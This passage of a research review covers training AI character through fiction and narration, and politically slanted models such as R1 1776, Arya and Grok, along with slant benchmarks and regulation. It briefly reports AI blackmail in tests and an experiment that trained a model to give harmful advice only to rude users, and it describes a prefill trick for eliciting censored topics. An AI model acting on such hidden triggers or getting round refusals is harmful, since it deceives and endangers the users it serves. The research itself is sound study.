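*The Consciousness Cluster* (2026) found that models trained to claim they are conscious showed further preferences. This resembles the inferred identities discussed earlier, except that the training concerned the model's nature rather than economics or food safety. Stated preferences belong to the second kind of result. A researcher could test whether a model acts on them by giving it a task in which satisfying a preference means doing it worse.

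*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that training a model to deny having preferences or experiences could make its self-reports less honest in general. The argument relies on an analogy with emergent misalignment, and the analogy holds only if the model itself represents the denials as false. If a model has no preferences, or no representation of whether it has any, learning to deny them would not necessarily teach it to deceive.

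### Silverbook's novels and invented beings

Aaron Silverbook set out to produce and publish a large amount of fiction about good AI. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that training sets include about a billion words of fiction about AI, 700 million of them about AI that misbehaves. He estimated that, at a few dollars per computer-written novel, $7,000 would double the amount of fiction about good AI on the internet. A grant programme gave him $5,000.

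The first result was a collection of 5,000 novels. According to Silverbook's announcement, he gave the models existing plots because most current models wrote shapeless ones. One novel retells *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion.

The second collection avoids the word "AI". Turner and a colleague had proposed stories about an invented, angel-like being that loves humanity and keeps to Anthropic's constitution under pressure. Researchers would train a model on these stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. Everything the model knew about the being would come from the stories, without the many associations, some of them sinister, that words such as "robot" and "AI" already have. Silverbook first planned to name the being with a diamond-shaped symbol, but a reader pointed out that an online subculture already used that symbol. Geodesic Research,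 the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, decided to add a new token to the model's vocabulary.

The group's paper included results for both collections in an appendix when it came out. Tice and colleagues added 5,219 of the novels (881 million tokens) to the later part of one model's pretraining, and 28,872 stories about the invented being (346 million tokens) to another's. Both models did much worse on the misalignment test than one trained on the synthetic documents about good AI, and Tice and colleagues call the results negative.

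They see some promise in the invented being, because a model trained on the stories and told that it was this being did better than the ordinary model. But they had also removed most text about AI from that model's pretraining data, and this filtering alone cut the rate from 45% to 31%. The improvement over the ordinary model could therefore come entirely from the filtering, so the fair comparison is with the filtered model that was not trained on the stories.

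The novels may also have been too long for this purpose. They averaged about 169,000 tokens, and the model could process only 16,384 at a time, so training would have split each book into ten or more pieces. Many of those pieces may have had little to do with the AI companion. Tice and colleagues make a similar point about fiction in general, which devotes much of its text to scenery and other characters.

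### Worked examples or narrative?

The failure of the novels supports the objection that the narrative about what AI is like adds nothing, and that a list of cases with model answers would work just as well. The synthetic documents that worked well were articles and stories in which an AI faced situations like those in the test, chose the right action and explained why it had rejected the wrong one. Tice and colleagues accept that this similarity to the test may be the main reason the documents did better than the fiction.

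Anthropic's results complicate the objection. Training on examples of good conduct in situations close to the test had only a small effect, while training on stories that weren't about blackmail reduced blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think stories help because a narrator can describe a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. But their stories also contain plenty of good conduct, and they didn't compare the stories with the same reasons written as plain argument.

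*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives better evidence that a model can learn from narration alone. The researchers generated short stories in which one person helps another with spreadsheets or gives emotional support. In one set, the helper gives good spreadsheet advice and never complains, but the narrator describes signs of reluctance, such as fingers pausing over the keyboard. The researchers removed any story that stated a preference outright. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight chat model, became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when offered an alternative. No character in the stories made such a choice, so the model had no example of it to copy.

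In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by slipping something harmful into the advice. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. This is closer to learning from examples, but the examples were fictional and the test was an ordinary chat about other subjects.

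All the characters in these stories are human, which is a problem for the strong version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis. If a chat model picks up habits from human characters, it could still learn blackmail from them after evil robots were removed from its training data. The researchers also found that models learn more from characters who resemble the assistant. When helpful characters responded to a certain phrase by mentioning bees and dismissive ones by mentioning crows, the trained assistant was more likely to mention bees. When a prompt made the model dismissive, it was more likely to mention crows.

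This might also help explain why Silverbook's novels had so little effect, since a companion on Huckleberry Finn's raft isn't much like a chat assistant, but the models and tests were too different to be sure. One could test this directly by writing the same decisions and reasons as stories and as plain case notes, each with either an AI or a human adviser, and training a separate copy of one model on each of the four versions. If the stories worked no better than the case notes, the narrative would be unnecessary. If the human adviser worked as well as the AI, the frame would not have to be about AI.

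## Products built to hold a political or national line

Researchers who fine-tune a model to study its politics usually describe the training data, but companies that sell a model with a political character often publish little beyond their aim. Outsiders then have to test the finished product, which combines the trained weights with hidden instructions and web search, any of which the company can change without notice.

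### R1 1776 and Chinese censorship

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. R1 refuses many questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 that year and named the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to Perplexity's model card, the aim was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship and provide "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

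For Perplexity's R1 1776, human experts first listed about 300 censored topics. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier to recognise these topics and used it to find matching questions among those users had given it permission to use, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. *R1dacted* (2025) puts the resulting dataset at 40,000 prompts, 500 times as many as PALMS used. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the training as fine-tuning on curated question-answer pairs.

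eWeek describes one answer before and after. The question was how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, the chip company. R1 made no forecast and reinforced China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. The model had stopped evading the question, but its frame had changed as well, because the problem was now what China might do.

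Perplexity evaluated R1 1776 on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and LLM judges rated how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. This evaluation tests the claim about censorship but not the claim to be unbiased, because a model that answered every question about Taiwan from the American government's point of view could get a perfect score. Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 matched R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

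Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, independently tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 for refusals. They made the model begin its reasoning with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let it continue, rather than starting from a fixed list of questions. They then used each topic it listed as the starting point for another search. To check a topic, they had the model write six requests about it, tried to get answers to them, and counted the topic as refused if the model refused at least half the time.

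At full precision, Perplexity's R1 1776 refused none of ten groups of topics sensitive in China, including human rights and the Chinese political system. A compressed version, which stored each weight in 8 bits to save memory, refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version during development but was serving the compressed one to customers through its API. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

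Rounding during compression may have undone some of the fine-tuning. Suppose the compressed format stores weights in steps of 0.01, and fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.121 to 0.124. Both values round to 0.12, so compression would erase the change. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Refusal rates measure only one way a model can hold a national line. In DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, nearly every refusal followed an empty reasoning section, and so did some longer answers that repeated official Chinese positions. A count of refusals would miss those longer answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports another kind of omission, in which sensitive terms appear in R1's reasoning but not in its answer. Across 99 heavily censored topics, the reasoning nearly always contained more words related to the prompt than the answer did. Reasoning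 often restates the question, though, so some of this gap would probably appear on harmless topics too.

Because both models are public, anyone could run a fuller before-and-after comparison by asking R1 and R1 1776 the same questions and recording the problem, cause and remedy each answer gives. A control version of R1, trained on 40,000 questions and answers about uncensored subjects, would show how much this kind of training reduces refusals regardless of subject. Questions about topics that embarrass the US government, such as American surveillance, would help to show whether the model had become more open in general or only more critical of China.

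### Arya and Grok in the Washington Post's test

Gab, a right-wing social media site, describes its Arya model as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Elon Musk has promoted Grok, from his company xAI (now part of SpaceX), as "truth-seeking" and opposed to "woke" ideas. In June 2026, The Washington Post tested both alongside four mainstream models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

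The Post took its questions from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and sent them through each model's API, with an instruction to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. To check consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had an open model from OpenAI classify the answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's 98% of the time.

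The table's model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and its shares come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

| Model | Left-leaning only | Both | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
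| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Arya didn't match Gab's description. Left-leaning arguments appeared in 97% of its answers and right-leaning ones in 50%. Schaul also writes that Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one. That ratio doesn't follow from the shares in the table, and he doesn't explain how the Post calculated it.

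The evidence that Grok leans left is much weaker. The table shows GPT-5.5's one right-leaning answer as 3%, so there were probably 30 questions. If so, Grok gave 12 answers that were only left-leaning and 10 that were only right-leaning, and changing two answers could have made the counts equal.

Mediaite groups Grok with Gemini as the most balanced models, and both score −7 points if we subtract the share of left-only answers from the share of right-only answers. But Gemini presented both sides of nearly every question, while Grok usually presented only one, sometimes the left's and sometimes the right's. The average doesn't show this difference, and neither would a central score on a political questionnaire.

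The 30-word limit may have made one-sided answers more common, and an Anthropic spokesperson objected that Claude usually has more room for context. But Gemini's results show that 30 words are enough to mention two positions. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Mentioning two positions isn't always desirable. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, and The Decoder says that on some of the topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

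The Post also didn't test how the models respond when a user presses them for an opinion. Vetto, a company that tests AI models, does so in a benchmark based on the 2026 Brazilian election. The benchmark scores whether a model declines to take sides without hinting at a preference through a sympathetic tone or one-sided language.

None of this shows how Gab or xAI gave their models a political character. If Arya's conservatism comes mainly from instructions in Gab's own app, a test through the API with the Post's instructions might have missed it. If Gab trained the model on conservative text, the training had little effect on its answers to these questions. Schaul doesn't report whether Gab's instructions were active during the test, and Gab didn't respond to his request for comment.

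The Decoder suggests that Grok's left-leaning answers come from training on the same data as other chatbots, or on their output. Because Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights that matches Musk's own, it also infers that somebody intervened on that topic. Both explanations are guesses based on Grok's answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots whose answers to political quizzes had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted, but either retraining or new instructions could have caused the change. Instructions alone can change a model's slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that many models become more neutral when prompted to.

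### Choosing candidates with and without web search

A study from October 2026 offers better evidence about where Grok's lean comes from. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

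Both models searched the web before answering. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It searched more for immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT-6.1 searched more for healthcare and abortion. GPT-6.1 also tended to look up the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican.

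Parikh then ran 30 of the races with search switched off and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT-6.1 chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five races. Grok chose three Democrats and declined in the other 27. Parikh concluded that GPT-6.1's preference is "in the weights" and that Grok's depends on its search terms and sources.

The conclusion about GPT-6.1 is reasonable for this prompt. The conclusion about Grok is less secure, because a model that declines to answer might still lean one way. Grok also had to choose what to search for, and that choice could come from its training or from hidden instructions. Every API request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Those tokens could hold a page or two of instructions,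 but they could just as well be technical directions for using tools.

The researchers could help separate these possibilities by swapping the search results, giving GPT-6.1 the pages Grok had found and vice versa. If the recommendations switched with the pages, the choice of sources would explain the difference. If each model still recommended the same party as before, the difference would come from its weights or instructions.

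The study doesn't show what voters normally see. In the initial test, the consumer versions of both chatbots declined to recommend anyone, though Parikh says simple prompts could get round this. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT in users' own accounts during and after the campaign. When users named an issue they cared about, ChatGPT picked one candidate as better in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 afterwards. Most of the later picks were Democrats.

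ChatGPT's sources had changed as well. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product, but none did afterwards. The researchers had also changed their question. Instead of asking whom to vote for, they asked whom the user should have voted for, and a model may treat a question about a past election as less risky. The increase might therefore come from the change in wording, the change in the product, or both.

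### A Ukrainian and a Russian version of the same model

Users may assume that a model adapted to a country's language also adopts that country's point of view. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested this assumption on Gemma 3 12B and three models built from it: the Ukrainian-oriented Lapa, the Russian-oriented Saiga, and MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute made for Ukrainian users.

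They chose ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine, including that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. For each, they described two opposing positions and asked the model what probability it gave to the factual, internationally recognised one. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One version of the prompt told the model to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments before giving a percentage. The other was conversational and asked for about three sentences on each position. These are the average results for the historian prompt in Russian:

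| Model | Probability given to the factual position | Difference from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 70% | – |
| Lapa | 50.5% | −19.5 points |
| MamayLM | 77.5% | +7.5 points |
| Saiga | 78% | +8 points |

The Ukrainian-oriented Lapa was the most receptive to Russian claims, and the Russian-oriented Saiga was the least. With the historian prompt, the average gap between them was 15 points in English, 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian.

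The largest difference was on the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, where Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Yet in Russian the two models listed similar facts, such as Ukraine's democratic institutions and the poor election results of its far-right parties. Saiga classified the Russian claims as propaganda, while Lapa presented them as legitimate historical arguments. A test of factual knowledge alone would probably have missed this difference in framing.

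Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's training text was mainly literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's included Russian journalism that debates and rebuts these claims. They didn't examine either dataset, so this is speculation. Lapa may also have followed the instruction to be neutral more literally than the others.

The percentages aren't very reliable. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was significantly stronger but gave it a probability of 35%, compared with 75% under the conversational prompt. MamayLM's advantage over the four-model average disappeared with the conversational prompt in Russian. The factual position was always labelled A, so a tendency to favour the first or second option could also have affected the scores. Swapping the labels would test for this.

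The result on the annexation of Crimea needs checking before anyone relies on it. All four models gave exactly 75%, and two produced identical text. Kamińska and Klynina attribute the agreement to the large amount of legal documentation on Crimea in the training data. But separately trained models rarely write identical passages, so an error in collecting or saving the answers could also explain it.

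The study shows that a model's language is a poor predictor of its politics. The developers may have been aiming only for fluent Ukrainian or Russian, not a particular view of the war, so the study doesn't show that deliberate training on a national point of view fails.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for slant

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political slant in late 2025. OpenAI's October test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each worded five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An LLM judge checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and declining to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that its models did well on neutral prompts and worse on emotionally charged ones.

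Anthropic's test, from November, uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides of 150 topics, such as requests for essays defending a Democratic policy and the Republican alternative. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing arguments, and whether the tested model refused either request. The same Claude model scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 96% for Grok 4 and 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

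Grok 4's score on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness looks hard to reconcile with the Post's finding that Grok 4.3 gave both sides only 27% of the time. The newer version may explain some of the difference, but the tests also define neutrality differently. A model could write equally good essays for either party and still say, when asked its view, that the Supreme Court's decision on corporate election spending should be overturned. It would do well on Anthropic's measure and badly on the Post's. A company that advertises a neutral model should therefore specify whether it means equal help for both sides, no opinions of its own, or both.

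### What China and the United States require

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that encourages the overthrow of the state or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets out how developers should test for this. Models must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions they ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample they ought to answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, so developers have to train models to give acceptable answers rather than avoid politics altogether. The Party-line answers in DeepSeek's model may reflect this requirement.

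The US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations.

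The word "intentionally" makes compliance hard to test from answers alone, because a leftward lean could come from ordinary web text without anyone choosing it. Comparing a chat model with its base model and a control would show whether the company's fine-tuning had shifted the lean, but an inspector would still need the training data and instructions to judge why. Agencies could more easily test for neutrality, by asking balanced pairs of questions and having people from both parties score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. In either country, the inspector should test the version that users receive, with the same compression, instructions and search tools. A test of the developer's own copy can miss problems in that version, as Perplexity's compressed model shows.
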